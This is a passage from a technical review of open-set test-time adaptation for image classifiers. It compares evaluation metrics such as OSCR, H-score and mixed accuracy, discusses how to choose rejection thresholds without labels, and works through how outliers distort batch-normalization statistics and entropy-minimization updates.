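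These limits help show whether accuracy or outlier detection is limiting a method's OSCR. On CIFAR-100-C, EATA combined with UniEnt+, the stronger version of Gao and colleagues' method, reached an AUROC of 94.2%, with 59.7% accuracy and 58.2% OSCR. Perfect outlier detection would have added at most 1.5 points of OSCR. Tent on CIFAR-10-C had 79.4% accuracy and 56.7% OSCR, so better detection could have added over 20 points.

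The three pairs that separate AUROC from OSCR in the example also show that AUROC is higher when the system is confident about a known-class sample that it gets wrong. A driver would rather have the system reject that prediction, but rejecting it lowers AUROC. This affects real results too. The source model of Gao and colleagues has 81.73% accuracy, 77.89% AUROC and 68.44% OSCR on CIFAR-10-C. Dividing OSCR by accuracy gives an AUROC of about 84% for the correctly classified samples alone. The same figures imply an AUROC of about 52% for the misclassified ones, so the model's confidence barely separates its mistakes from outliers.

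**The H-score** is the harmonic mean of accuracy and AUROC, as Yu and colleagues define it:

H = 2 × Accuracy × AUROC / (Accuracy + AUROC)

A harmonic mean stays close to the smaller of its two inputs, so a method with very low accuracy gets a low H-score even if its AUROC is high. In the example, accuracy and AUROC are both 80%, so the H-score is also 80%.

The H-score doesn't measure whether the samples the model classifies correctly are also the ones it separates from the outliers. If the mistake in the example moves from the sample at 0.70 to the one at 0.95, accuracy, AUROC and H-score all stay at 80%, but OSCR falls to 60%. If it moves to the one at 0.40 instead, OSCR rises to 70%. This last case is the best of the three for a user, because a slightly higher threshold would remove the mistake.

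The same thing happens in published results, though the differences are small. *Mitigating the ID-OOD Tradeoff in Open-Set Test-Time Adaptation* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares its method with UniEnt on TinyImageNet-C, adding each to Tent. The paper's method had higher accuracy (37.32% against 37.23%) and AUROC (64.01% against 63.92%), so its H-score would also be higher. But its OSCR was lower, at 29.75% against 30.18%.

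A second weakness of the H-score is that it gives partial credit to useless detectors. Random outlier scores give an AUROC of 50%, which the formula counts as half of the maximum score. The table below compares the worked example with the same classifier and random outlier scores, assuming a large sample.

| Metric | Worked example | Random outlier scores |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 80% | 80% |
| AUROC | 80% | 50% |
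| FPR95 | 50% | 95% |
| OSCR | 65% | 40% |
| H-score | 80% | 61.5% |

Papers also differ in how they calculate the H-score. Zhao and colleagues report one for an experiment in which a model trained to recognize human actions in video clips adapts to clips of animals or cartoon characters. Their figures match the harmonic mean of accuracy, AUROC and 100% − FPR95. For UniEnt on cartoon characters, with 41.0% accuracy, 31.9% AUROC and 98.7% FPR95, they give an H-score of 3.6%. The two-part formula, which uses only accuracy and AUROC, would give about 35.9%.

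### Which papers use which

Li and Shelhamer add a metric called mixed accuracy. At a chosen threshold, it averages the share of known-class samples that the system accepts and labels correctly with the share of outliers that it rejects.

| Paper | Outlier detection | Combined metric | Outlier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues, 2023 | None in the main results | None | None |
| Gao and colleagues, 2024 | AUROC, FPR95 | OSCR | Energy |
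| Yu and colleagues, 2024 | AUROC | Two-part H-score | Entropy |
| Zhao and colleagues, 2026 | AUROC, FPR95 | OSCR; three-part H-score for video | Energy |
| Li and Shelhamer, 2026 | AUROC, FPR95 | OSCR, mixed accuracy | Entropy or top probability for mixed accuracy; apparently energy otherwise |
| Hu and colleagues, 2026 | AUROC, FPR95 | OSCR | Apparently energy |

The last entry is inferred from matching results. On CIFAR-10-C, the source model of Hu and colleagues has the same accuracy, AUROC and OSCR, to two decimals, as that of Gao and colleagues, who use the energy score.

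OSCR has become the usual combined metric in the 2026 papers, so the H-scores from Yu and colleagues are hard to compare with newer results. The accuracy and AUROC that Yu and colleagues published narrow the range of possible OSCR values but don't determine the exact one.

### Reading the ImageNet-C results from 2024

Yu and colleagues tested the following five baselines on ImageNet-C in 2024. BN Stats recomputes the normalization statistics on the test batches and changes nothing else. Like Tent, EATA and SAR minimize entropy, but they leave uncertain inputs out of the update. All values are percentages.

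| Metric and outliers | Source | BN Stats | Tent | EATA | SAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, Places365-C | 18.2 | 31.1 | 34.9 | 46.4 | 44.9 |
| Accuracy, Textures-C | 18.2 | 31.6 | 39.0 | 46.4 | 45.6 |
| AUROC, Places365-C | 61.6 | 67.7 | 51.8 | 72.6 | 73.3 |
| AUROC, Textures-C | 54.6 | 61.2 | 48.6 | 62.2 | 67.0 |
| H-score, Places365-C | 26.1 | 41.1 | 39.5 | 56.0 | 55.0 |
| H-score, Textures-C | 25.8 | 40.7 | 42.0 | 52.8 | 54.0 |

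Updating only the batch normalization statistics (BN Stats) improves both accuracy and AUROC. With Places365-C outliers, Tent gains 3.8 points of accuracy over BN Stats but loses 15.9 points of AUROC, which leaves it barely better than chance at separating unfamiliar scenes from familiar objects. Yu and colleagues attribute such declines to Tent lowering the entropy of every input. EATA and SAR beat the source model on both measures, so adaptation can improve accuracy without lowering AUROC.

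Tent looks much better on H-score than on AUROC. Its H-score is 39.5%, compared with 26.1% for the source model, because accuracy nearly doubles from a low level, even though AUROC falls by almost ten points. With Textures-C, Tent even has a higher H-score than BN Stats, despite an AUROC below 50%. The AUROC rows are the best place to start for anyone who needs the system to flag unfamiliar inputs.

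The table gives an H-score of 39.5, but the harmonic mean of 34.9 and 51.8 is 41.7. The gap would make sense if Yu and colleagues computed an H-score for each corruption and then averaged those, though they say only that all the results are averages over the 15 corruptions. Suppose there were just two corruptions, and a method had 60% accuracy and 60% AUROC on the first, and 10% accuracy and 40% AUROC on the second. Its H-scores would be 60% and 16%, which average 38%. Averaging accuracy and AUROC first would give 35% and 50%, and their harmonic mean is 41.2%.

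The average of the H-scores across corruptions can never exceed the harmonic mean of the average accuracy and average AUROC, and all ten H-scores in the table are below it. The gap is about two points for Tent and the source model on Places365-C and less than one for EATA and SAR. A wide gap suggests that a method does well on some corruptions and badly on others, which the averages alone don't show.

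### Accuracy once the system has to reject outliers

Accuracy in all these tables assumes that the system accepts everything. In mixed accuracy, a known-class sample that the system rejects counts as an error, even if the predicted class was right. With t as the threshold on the outlier score:

Mixed accuracy = ½ × (share of known-class samples accepted and correct at t + share of outliers rejected at t)

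The first share is the height of the OSCR curve at the chosen threshold, so mixed accuracy uses one point of the curve, while OSCR averages over all of it. Mixed accuracy is half the ordinary accuracy if the system accepts every input, and 50% if it rejects every input. In the worked example, the best mixed accuracy is 70%, at a threshold of 0.85. At that threshold, the system rejects all the outliers, but its accuracy on known classes falls from 80% to 40%.

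For each method, Li and Shelhamer chose the threshold that gave the best mixed accuracy. The results below are for CIFAR-10-C with SVHN-C outliers, using entropy as the score.

| Method | Known-class accuracy, accepting everything | Known-class accuracy at the threshold | Outliers rejected | Mixed accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tent | 85.26 | 70.19 | 59.79 | 64.99 |
| OSTTA | 85.10 | 69.43 | 65.24 | 67.34 |
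| SoTTA | 86.15 | 72.98 | 43.97 | 58.48 |
| SAR | 85.49 | 66.08 | 78.50 | 72.29 |
| UniEnt | 84.65 | 65.22 | 89.54 | 77.38 |

The five methods are within 1.5 points of each other on ordinary accuracy, but they span almost 19 points on mixed accuracy. SoTTA, the method of Gong and colleagues, has the highest ordinary accuracy and the lowest mixed accuracy, only 8.5 points above a system that rejects everything. UniEnt ranks last on ordinary accuracy and first on mixed accuracy.

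The threshold lowers Tent's known-class accuracy by 15 points because it rejects more than one in six correct predictions, and the system still accepts 40% of the outliers. With the top probability as the score, Tent's known-class accuracy is higher (74.81%), but it rejects fewer outliers (49.22%) and its mixed accuracy drops to 62.02%. Entropy gives higher mixed accuracy for four of the five methods in the table, and the two scores give nearly the same result for UniEnt.

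Mixed accuracy gives known-class samples and outliers equal weight, whatever their numbers, which can be the wrong choice for a deployed system. If every error is equally bad and Tent's rates stay as they are in the table, the threshold loses 15.07% of the known-class samples and catches 59.79% of the outliers. It therefore prevents more errors than it causes only if outliers make up more than about 20% of the stream. At a 5% share, accepting every sample would be right 81% of the time, compared with about 70% using the threshold. Missing an outlier is often worse than rejecting a known-class sample, since driving into an unfamiliar object is worse than asking for help with a familiar one. The right trade-off depends on how bad each error is and on the outlier share, but mixed accuracy fixes both in advance.

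### Choosing a threshold without labels

AUROC and OSCR average over all thresholds, so they don't require choosing one. FPR95 uses a single threshold, but finding it requires knowing which inputs belong to known classes. A deployed system needs a specific threshold, chosen without that knowledge.

According to *PACO* (2026), a paper on discovering new categories in a stream, most work still treats thresholds as settings to tune by hand. Researchers adjust them on validation data, derive them from assumptions about the unknown classes, or tie them to the test-time updates. *PACO* instead calibrates its thresholds before the stream starts, using practice tasks built from a labeled set of known classes. This often isn't possible in test-time adaptation, because the operator may have no labeled data.

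Another way is to find the threshold from the scores themselves, by looking for two groups. Zhao and colleagues tested rules for doing this. For each benchmark, they measured how often a rule correctly sorted inputs into known-class samples and outliers, regardless of the predicted class, and compared the rules with the best threshold chosen in hindsight. One rule was k-means, which splits the scores into two compact clusters.

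| Rule | CIFAR-10-C | CIFAR-100-C | TinyImageNet-C | ImageNet-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy, k-means | 70.16 | 67.73 | 56.79 | 58.33 |
| Entropy, best threshold | 75.98 | 70.15 | 59.90 | 67.08 |
| Energy, k-means | 73.92 | 65.86 | 56.78 | 55.00 |
| Energy, best threshold | 75.43 | 68.79 | 60.54 | 65.42 |

The drop from not having labels ranges from 1.5 points for energy on CIFAR-10-C to more than 10 on ImageNet-C. The overlap between the groups' scores is a bigger problem, since even the best threshold puts a third of the inputs in the wrong group on ImageNet-C.

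The best threshold also depends on what counts as an error. In the worked example, if both groups count equally, a threshold of 0.55 separates them best, with 77.5% correct. The best threshold for mixed accuracy is 0.85, because the additional known-class samples accepted at 0.55 include the misclassified one.

Hu and colleagues derive a condition under which a single fixed threshold τ makes no sorting errors over an entire stream. If S is the outlier score, it is

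highest S of any known-class sample < τ ≤ lowest S of any outlier

where the highest and lowest are over all batches. That amounts to an AUROC of 100% on the pooled scores. They also point out a complication in their own method, which rescales one part of its score within each batch so that it runs from 0 to about 1. An input with a raw uncertainty of 0.5 gets a rescaled value of 0.5 in a batch whose raw values range from 0.2 to 0.8, and 0.8 in a batch where they range from 0.1 to 0.6. The same image can therefore fall on different sides of the threshold depending on the other images in its batch. And in a batch with no outliers, the most uncertain known-class sample still gets a value close to 1.

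Two papers on vision-language models, which classify an image by comparing it with written class names, adjust the threshold instead of fixing it. *Cross-modal Proxy Evolving for OOD Detection with Vision-Language Models* (2026) argues that a fixed threshold assumes stable scores, but that the scale and separation of real scores vary between test environments. Its method picks the threshold that splits the scores into the most compact accepted and rejected clusters, and can repeat this over a sliding window of recent inputs. *CLIPTTA* (2025) treats the threshold as a parameter and optimizes it along with the model.

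The compactness rule splits the nine confidences in the worked example between 0.60 and 0.50, which gives a mixed accuracy of 67.5%, close to the best possible 70%. But the rule always divides the samples into two clusters, whether or not there are two. If the window contains only the five known-class samples, the most compact split is between 0.90 and 0.70, and the system rejects three of the five. To avoid this, the system would first need a way to detect whether the window contains any outliers.

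### Scores that drift as the model adapts

A good threshold can also stop working because the model changes. Zhao and colleagues tracked the length of a model's feature vector, the list of numbers that the last layer turns into logits, on CIFAR-10-C with SVHN-C outliers. The lengths stayed stable without adaptation but kept growing with entropy minimization, even though the update used only the inputs that the method identified as known-class samples. Because the last layer is frozen, longer feature vectors mean larger logits.

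Scaling up the logits changes all three outlier scores. Doubling the logits (2, 1, 0) to (4, 2, 0) raises the top probability from 0.67 to 0.87, cuts the entropy from 0.83 to 0.44 and lowers the energy from −2.41 to −4.14. The predicted class and the direction of the feature vector stay the same, but a system that accepts inputs with a top probability of at least 0.8 would reject this input before the doubling and accept it afterward.

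The usual metrics can fail to detect this because they depend only on the order of the scores. Suppose adaptation moves every confidence in the worked example halfway to 1. The known-class samples are now at 0.975, 0.95, 0.85, 0.80 and 0.70, and the outliers are at 0.90, 0.75, 0.65 and 0.60. Accuracy, AUROC, FPR95, OSCR and H-score don't change, but a threshold of 0.55 now accepts all four outliers instead of one.

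Averaging over corruptions hides drift in another way. If researchers compute AUROC separately for fog and for snow and then average, they never compare an outlier in fog with a car in snow. In effect, each corruption gets its own thresholds, while a deployed system with one threshold has to use it in all weather.

Over long runs, the order of the scores also changes, and the choice of metric then matters a great deal. Gao and colleagues ran Tent through the CIFAR-10-C corruptions ten times without a reset. Between the first round and the tenth, its accuracy fell from 79.4% to 32.6% and its OSCR from 56.7% to 20.9%. The detection metrics showed little of this collapse. AUROC fell by less than five points, and FPR95 improved slightly, from 95.9% to 93.2%.

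Li and Shelhamer come closest to testing a threshold as a deployed system would use it. On CIFAR-10-C they apply one threshold to all 15 corruptions, so a method loses mixed accuracy if its scores shift from one corruption to another, such as from noise to fog. But they reset the model before each corruption, so the test leaves out the drift that would build up over a longer run.

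## How outliers corrupt normalization statistics and entropy updates

Outliers can harm Tent at two points. In the forward pass, they affect the mean and variance used to normalize every image in the batch. In the backward pass, their entropy contributes to the gradient that updates the scales and shifts. In 2024, Gao and colleagues used both effects to explain why existing methods did worse when the stream included unknown classes. They argue that outliers distort the normalization statistics, which makes the parameter updates unreliable, and that lowering the entropy of outliers makes the model's confidence less informative.

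Distorted normalization statistics affect only the current batch, because the model recomputes them for the next one, but a bad update to the scales and shifts stays in the model and affects every later batch.

### Statistics from a mixed batch

Take one channel of a batch-normalization layer, and let r be the outlier share of the batch. The channel's values have mean μ_k and variance σ_k² for the known-class samples, and mean μ_o and variance σ_o² for the outliers. Every image contributes the same number of values to the channel, so the batch mean is a weighted average:

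μ = (1 − r)μ_k + rμ_o

The batch variance is the mean of the squared values minus the square of the mean. The mean of the squared values is (1 − r)(σ_k² + μ_k²) + r(σ_o² + μ_o²). Subtracting μ² and collecting terms gives

σ² = (1 − r)σ_k² + rσ_o² + r(1 − r)(μ_o − μ_k)²

The last term is extra variance from the gap between the two means. It grows with the square of the gap, so outliers that produce ordinary activations barely affect it.

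Suppose the known-class samples have mean 0, the outliers have mean 2, and both groups have variance 1. If the layer normalized with statistics from the known-class samples alone, their mean would stay at 0. The table shows what happens when it uses statistics from the whole batch.

| Outlier share | Batch mean | Batch standard deviation | Known-class mean after normalization | Outlier mean after normalization | Known-class values above zero |
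|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | None | 50% |
| 0.2 | 0.4 | 1.28 | −0.31 | 1.25 | 34% |
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.41 | −0.71 | 0.71 | 16% |

The last column assumes bell-shaped distributions, a scale of 1 and a shift of 0. It matters because these networks usually apply a ReLU next, which replaces negative values with zero. Half of the known-class values in this channel would pass through the ReLU with clean statistics, but only about one in six would with 50% outliers. The next normalization layer rescales what it receives, but it can't restore values that the ReLU has set to zero.

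The result also depends on which images share a batch. At an outlier share of 0.1, the known-class mean would be −0.17, and at 0.3 it would be −0.44. The same photograph of a car therefore produces different activations, and possibly a different prediction, when more garbage trucks are in the batch.

Very extreme outliers cause a different problem: they compress the known-class values. With a gap of 10 instead of 2 and an outlier share of 0.2, the batch standard deviation rises to 4.12. After normalization, the known-class mean moves only to −0.49, but the standard deviation of the known-class values shrinks from 1 to 0.24. The differences between a car and a truck in this channel shrink by the same factor.

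Even so, statistics from a mixed batch can be much better than statistics from training. In the earlier snow example, a channel had mean 2 and standard deviation 1 in training, and snow moved these to 5 and 2. Normalizing with the training statistics gives the known-class samples a mean of 3 instead of 0. If a fifth of the snowy batch is outliers with mean 9 and standard deviation 2, normalizing with the batch statistics gives the known-class samples a mean of −0.31.

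BN Stats, the baseline that only recomputes the normalization statistics, has no entropy step, so comparing its accuracy with and without outliers isolates the effect of distorted statistics. Lee and colleagues, who call it BN Adapt, ran this comparison in 2023 with outliers making up half of every batch. Outliers raised its error from 14.49% to 15.73% on CIFAR-10-C, from 39.26% to 42.67% on CIFAR-100-C and from 61.90% to 63.00% on TinyImageNet-C. Even with outliers, its errors were lower than the source model's, which were 18.27%, 46.75% and 76.71%.

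How much outliers harm BN Stats depends on their kind. In 2024 experiments by Yu and colleagues, BN Stats reached 79.0% accuracy on CIFAR-10-C without outliers. At an outlier share of 20%, accuracy barely changed with house numbers (78.7%), LSUN scenes (79.4%) or TinyImageNet objects (79.0%), but it fell to 72.9% with the Noise outliers. On CIFAR-100-C, Noise lowered accuracy from 53.7% to 45.8%, and no other outlier set lowered it by more than one point. The random patterns in Noise probably produce activations far from those of any photograph, which would make the gap between the means large in many channels.

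### The gradient of the entropy

The entropy step can be worked out for one input at a time. When logit z_k changes, the softmax probabilities respond as follows, where the square bracket equals 1 if c and k are the same class and 0 otherwise:

∂p_c/∂z_k = p_c([c = k] − p_k)

Raising a logit raises the probability of its own class and lowers all the others, and these changes add up to zero. Since H = −Σ_c p_c log p_c, the chain rule gives

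∂H/∂z_k = −Σ_c (log p_c + 1) ∂p_c/∂z_k

The "+1" contributes nothing, because the changes in probability add up to zero. Substituting the first formula leaves

∂H/∂z_k = −p_k log p_k + p_k Σ_c p_c log p_c = −p_k(log p_k + H)

For the probabilities (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), the entropy is 1.03 and its gradient with respect to the logits is about (−0.17, 0.05, 0.12). Gradient descent moves against the gradient, so it raises the first logit and lowers the other two. If it could change the logits directly with a step size of 1, the probabilities would become (0.56, 0.27, 0.17).

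A descent step raises a logit whenever its class has a probability above e^(−H), which is 0.36 in this example. The leading class is never below that threshold, because H is an average of the values −log p_c and can't be smaller than the smallest of them. Descent therefore favors the leading class whatever the input shows. This helps if the input is a photograph of a car and the leading class is "car", but if the input is a garbage truck and the leading class is "road", the step makes the model more confident in a wrong answer.

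The push is not equally strong for every input. If all C classes are equally likely, log p_k equals −log C and H equals log C, so the gradient is zero. It also approaches zero as one probability approaches 1, because H and log p_k vanish for the leading class and p_k vanishes for the rest. Between these extremes, suppose the leading class has probability p and the other classes share the remainder equally. The push on the leading logit then has size

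p(1 − p) log((C − 1)p / (1 − p))

For ten classes, this gives the following values.

| Probability of the leading class | Size of the push |
|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0 |
| 0.30 | 0.28 |
| 0.50 | 0.55 |
| 0.67 | 0.64 |
| 0.90 | 0.40 |
| 0.99 | 0.07 |

The peak is at a probability of about 0.67 for ten classes and 0.57 for a thousand. At the level of the logits, then, outliers do the most harm when the model is roughly half-confident about them. They have little effect when the model is completely unsure about them or classifies them with near certainty, although outliers of the second kind are hard to detect anyway.

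Outliers can therefore have more influence than their numbers suggest. If a batch has four known-class samples with confidence 0.99 for every outlier with confidence 0.50, the outliers make up a fifth of the batch but contribute about two-thirds of the total gradient on the leading logits. The imbalance will usually be smaller, because the model is often much less confident on heavily corrupted known-class samples.

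This argument holds only if outliers fall in the middle range in practice. *Reliable Neural Collapse Approximation for Open-World Test-Time Adaptation* (Lin, Pan and colleagues, 2026) plots the entropies that a CIFAR-10 model gives to CIFAR-10-C images and to two kinds of outliers, Gaussian noise and house numbers. Both kinds overlapped with the known-class samples, so many outliers had the same entropy as images that the update is supposed to use.

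### How shared parameters carry the error to known classes

Tent updates only the scales and shifts that every image shares, so it can't directly change the logits of one image. The gradient for a shared parameter averages contributions from the whole batch, and a large contribution from an outlier can outweigh a small one from a known-class sample.

A toy classifier with one channel and two classes, road and car, shows how this can produce an error. The channel's output is x′ = γx̄ + β, starting from γ = 1 and β = 0. The logit for road is x′ and the logit for car is −x′. The batch contains two images:

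- A blurred car has x̄ = −0.1, so the model correctly labels it as a car with probability 0.55.
- A garbage truck has x̄ = 0.8, so the model labels it as road with probability 0.83.

The derivative of the entropy with respect to β is about 0.10 for the car and −0.45 for the truck. Lowering β would therefore make the model more confident about the car, while raising it would make the model more confident about the truck. The average is −0.17, so gradient descent raises β. The average derivative for γ is −0.18, again mostly because of the truck.

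With a deliberately large step size of 1, β becomes 0.17 and γ becomes 1.18. The car now has x′ = 0.06, and the model labels it as road with probability 0.53. A batch containing only the car would have moved β to −0.10 and raised the probability of "car" to 0.60. The example keeps x̄ fixed for both images, so the error comes entirely from the changed parameters. These changes would also affect a similar car in the next batch, even without a garbage truck in that batch.

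Real networks have thousands of scales and shifts and update them in much smaller steps, and updates from different images can cancel out. The danger is greatest when many outliers change these parameters in the same direction for a long time.

Lee and colleagues tested how outliers affect adaptation through the loss alone. They adapted a network trained on video game images to three street-scene datasets in sequence: Cityscapes, BDD-100K and Mapillary. In one run, they used the true labels to exclude every outlier pixel from the backward pass. These pixels still went through the forward pass, so they could affect the normalization statistics. The values are mean intersection-over-union, in percent. Both Tent runs used the normalization scheme TTN.

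| | Cityscapes | BDD-100K | Mapillary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source model | 34.74 | 16.15 | 36.97 |
| TTN, no entropy step | 46.28 | 28.07 | 45.46 |
| Tent | 46.73 | 29.59 | 35.69 |
| Tent, no outlier pixels in the loss | 47.04 | 31.12 | 38.66 |

Removing the outliers gained 0.3 points on the first dataset, 1.5 on the second and 3.0 on the third. This growth is consistent with accumulating errors, but the three datasets also contain different objects. On Mapillary, the adapted model was slightly worse than the source model with the outlier pixels included and slightly better with them removed.

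On Mapillary, Tent was 9.8 points worse than TTN without the entropy step, but removing the outliers recovered only 3.0 of those points. Lee and colleagues attribute much of the remaining loss to known-class pixels that the model misclassified.

### Which cause does more damage to outlier detection

Comparing the source model, BN Stats and Tent gives a rough idea of how much each cause contributes, because BN Stats changes only the statistics and Tent adds the entropy step. The table below gives the AUROC for all three. The rows with 20% outliers come from Yu and colleagues, and those with 50% come from Gao and colleagues.

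| Known classes | Outliers | Share | Source | BN Stats | Tent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | Noise | 20% | 70.4 | 68.6 | 48.7 |
| CIFAR-10-C | SVHN-C | 20% | 67.4 | 75.3 | 54.9 |
| CIFAR-10-C | LSUN-C | 20% | 62.8 | 79.4 | 62.3 |
| CIFAR-10-C | TinyImageNet-C | 20% | 64.5 | 72.9 | 65.6 |
| CIFAR-10-C | Average of these four | 20% | 66.3 | 74.0 | 57.9 |
| CIFAR-10-C | SVHN-C | 50% | 77.89 | 80.40 | 65.39 |
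| CIFAR-100-C | Average of the same four | 20% | 52.0 | 74.0 | 66.8 |
| CIFAR-100-C | SVHN-C | 50% | 60.55 | 72.45 | 65.00 |

In both papers, new normalization statistics improved the separation on CIFAR-10-C, but the entropy step more than reversed the gain. In the 2024 experiments by Yu and colleagues, average separation rose by 7.7 points with the new statistics, then fell by 16.1 after the entropy step. The entropy step also raised accuracy from 77.5% to 80.1%, so anyone who looked only at accuracy would have preferred Tent. Yu and colleagues found the same pattern on ImageNet-C with Places365-C outliers.

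Noise is the exception on CIFAR-10-C, where new statistics lowered its AUROC from 70.4% to 68.6%. Noise also reduced the accuracy of BN Stats more than any other outlier set did. The entropy step then lowered the AUROC by another 19.9 points, a larger drop than the new statistics caused. On CIFAR-100-C, new statistics instead raised the AUROC on Noise from 43.1% to 80.9%, and Tent then lowered it to 55.8%.

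On CIFAR-100-C, nearly all of Tent's average drop in performance comes from Noise. The entropy step lowered performance by 2.1 points with house numbers and 1.4 with LSUN scenes, but did not lower it with TinyImageNet objects. Gao and colleagues measured a drop of 7.5 points with house numbers on the same benchmark, but they used more outliers and a different source model. In both papers, Tent's average on CIFAR-100-C was still better than the source model's.

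The comparison has two limits. The step from the source model to BN Stats both corrects the covariate shift and lets outliers into the statistics, so a net gain doesn't mean that the outliers were harmless. A cleaner test would compute the statistics from the known-class samples alone and use them to score the outliers. The step from BN Stats to Tent also includes updates on misclassified known-class samples, as in the road scenes.

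The two causes also interact. Distorted activations change the predictions, which determine the entropy gradient. Gao and colleagues include this interaction in their explanation, but it can't be measured with BN Stats, which never updates the parameters. They also found that Tent raised AUROC in a network with layer normalization, which computes its statistics from one image at a time, so the entropy step doesn't always harm detection.

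### Why the entropy step can mix the two groups

Lower entropy alone doesn't explain a lower AUROC, which depends only on the order of the scores. Some outliers have to overtake known-class samples.

The entropy gradient may explain how outliers could become more confident than some known-class samples. Known-class samples that are already confident have little confidence left to gain, while half-confident outliers can gain enough to overtake known-class samples that corruption has made uncertain. Outliers that resemble one another may gain confidence especially fast because their gradients move the shared parameters in the same direction, whereas gradients from ten different kinds of known objects are more likely to conflict.

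The CIFAR-10-C results are consistent with this. The entropy step lowered AUROC by 19.9 points when the outliers were Noise, 20.4 with house numbers and 17.1 with LSUN scenes, but only 7.3 with the varied objects of TinyImageNet. When Yu and colleagues instead held out two of the ten CIFAR-10 classes as outliers, AUROC fell by one point, from 66.9% to 65.9%.

However, TinyImageNet objects and held-out CIFAR-10 classes also look more like the known classes, so updates on them may do less harm for that reason. Gao and colleagues tested variety more directly by changing the number of outlier classes from two to ten while keeping the number of images constant. Tent's OSCR stayed between 48.3% and 51.7%, with no clear trend. This is some evidence that variety matters little, although ten kinds of digits are still much more alike than ten kinds of objects.

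Tent's performance also depends heavily on the learning rate. Gao and colleagues measured its OSCR at four learning rates on CIFAR-100-C with 50% outliers. BN Stats, which has no learning rate, scored 47.10%.

| Learning rate | Tent's OSCR |
|---|---|
| 0.005 | 10.60% |
| 0.001 | 42.24% |
| 0.0005 | 42.38% |
| 0.0001 | 48.36% |

Despite the outliers, Tent was slightly better than BN Stats at the smallest learning rate, but it was almost useless at the largest. The main results use a rate of 0.001, which was too high for a stream with this many outliers and caused some of the damage in the earlier comparison. An operator without labels would have had no direct way to know that the rate was too high.

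### Accuracy after one round and after fifty

Experiments by Lee and colleagues (2023) show how the damage to accuracy builds up. In one round, the model goes through all 15 corruptions without a reset. The table gives error rates on CIFAR-10-C with SVHN-C as the outliers. The source model's error on CIFAR-10-C is 18.27%.

| | No outliers, 1 round | Outliers, 1 round | No outliers, 50 rounds | Outliers, 50 rounds |
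|---|---|---|---|---|
| BN Stats | 14.49% | 15.73% | 14.49% | 15.73% |
| Tent | 12.56% | 27.80% | 45.84% | 85.22% |

Over one round without outliers, Tent's entropy step cut the error by about two points compared with BN Stats. With outliers, it added 12 points and left Tent worse than the source model. Outliers raised the error of BN Stats by 1.2 points and that of Tent by 15.2, so about 14 points of Tent's increase appeared only when the model updated its parameters. Distorted statistics may still account for some of those 14 points, for the reason given above.

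BN Stats gives identical results after one round and after fifty because it carries nothing over between batches. Tent's error with outliers reached 85.22%, close to the 90% expected from random guessing among ten classes.

Even without outliers, Tent's error rose from 12.56% to 45.84% after fifty rounds, more than twice the source model's error. Wrong predictions on known classes can cause this failure by themselves, and outliers speed it up. On TinyImageNet-C, Tent's error after fifty rounds was already 98.10% without outliers, so adding them could raise it only slightly, to 99.16%.

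Two other networks gave similar results on CIFAR-10-C. With outliers, Tent's error rose from 22.76% after one round to 83.62% after fifty for a ResNet-50, and from 32.74% to 77.72% for a WideResNet-28. Without outliers, the errors after fifty rounds were 61.69% and 56.00%, respectively.

The exact figures should be read with caution. Lee and colleagues report the same error after fifty rounds with outliers, 85.22%, for both CIFAR-10-C and CIFAR-100-C. This could be a coincidence or a copying error, and their averages use the same number for both. The one-round result is also hard to reproduce closely. Gao and colleagues used the same network, outliers, batch size and learning rate, and got almost the same error for BN Stats (15.80%, compared with 15.73% earlier), but their error for Tent was 20.62%, seven points below the earlier 27.80%. Neither paper explains the difference, but small changes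 in a run may matter more when each update affects all the later ones.

These errors show that Tent has no mechanism to stop errors from accumulating. They can't be used to predict errors on a deployed camera, because fifty passes over the same photographs is an artificial test.

Resets limit this accumulation, but they protect accuracy better than outlier detection. Li and Shelhamer restored the source model before every corruption, and Tent reached 85.26% accuracy and 70.02% AUROC on CIFAR-10-C with house numbers as outliers. In the continual run by Gao and colleagues, it reached 79.38% and 65.39%. The comparison is reasonable because both papers apparently start from the same source model, though other settings may differ. With resets, Tent's accuracy was about one point above the 84.20% of BN Stats, but its AUROC was still more than ten points lower. Adapting to a single corruption was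 apparently enough to damage outlier detection, while accuracy took longer to fall.

### Does the entropy of outliers fall during adaptation?

In one of Li and Shelhamer's ImageNet-C tests, whole batches of outliers (corrupted ImageNet-O images) alternate with whole batches of known-class samples. The outliers therefore cannot distort the statistics of a known-class batch, but updates on the outlier batches still change the parameters.

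Tent reached 5.7% accuracy when the batches alternated and 5.6% when every batch was half outliers. Separating the outliers into their own batches should have helped more if distorted statistics were the main cause of Tent's low accuracy, so the result suggests that the entropy updates were. This evidence is weak, though, because Tent had largely collapsed in this continual run for other reasons. Even without outliers it reached only 9.6%, compared with 18.2% for the source model.

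Li and Shelhamer then measured how the loss changed in a run with two outlier batches between known-class batches. During the first pass over the outliers, the mean change was −0.0182 on outlier batches (standard deviation 0.1709) and −0.0035 on known-class batches (standard deviation 0.2602). They conclude that the loss on outliers falls as adaptation proceeds, so the model becomes more confident about inputs it can't classify correctly.

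The direction agrees with the entropy gradient, but the mean is small compared with the spread. If the changes roughly follow a bell curve, the loss still rose in about 46% of the outlier measurements. The paper doesn't give the number of measurements, so it is unclear whether the mean of −0.0182 differs reliably from zero. It would take about 350 independent measurements to put the mean two standard errors below zero. The 2,000 images of ImageNet-O fill about 32 batches of 64. If the first pass means one run through those images, the standard error is about 0.03, which is larger than the mean's distance from zero.

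The paper also doesn't define the change precisely. It could be the difference in loss on the same batch before and after an update, or between one outlier batch and the next. In the second case, the changes add up to the last loss minus the first, so their mean depends only on the first and last batches, including how difficult their images happened to be.

The figures measure changes in the loss, not its level, so they don't support Li and Shelhamer's further conclusion that outliers have larger and more concentrated losses than known-class samples. They also don't establish that the loss fell faster on outliers, because the two means differ by 0.0147, less than a tenth of either standard deviation. Outlier detection gets worse only if outliers gain confidence relative to known-class samples. Measuring the entropy of a fixed set of outliers and a fixed set of known-class samples before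 and after adaptation would test directly whether they do.

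## Keeping outliers out of the update

The most direct way to protect an entropy update from outliers is to leave them out of the loss, so that they add nothing to the gradient. The system has no labels to identify outliers, so it needs a test that works without them. Filtering the loss affects only the backward pass, so rejected outliers can still distort the normalization statistics.

### Fixed limits on entropy

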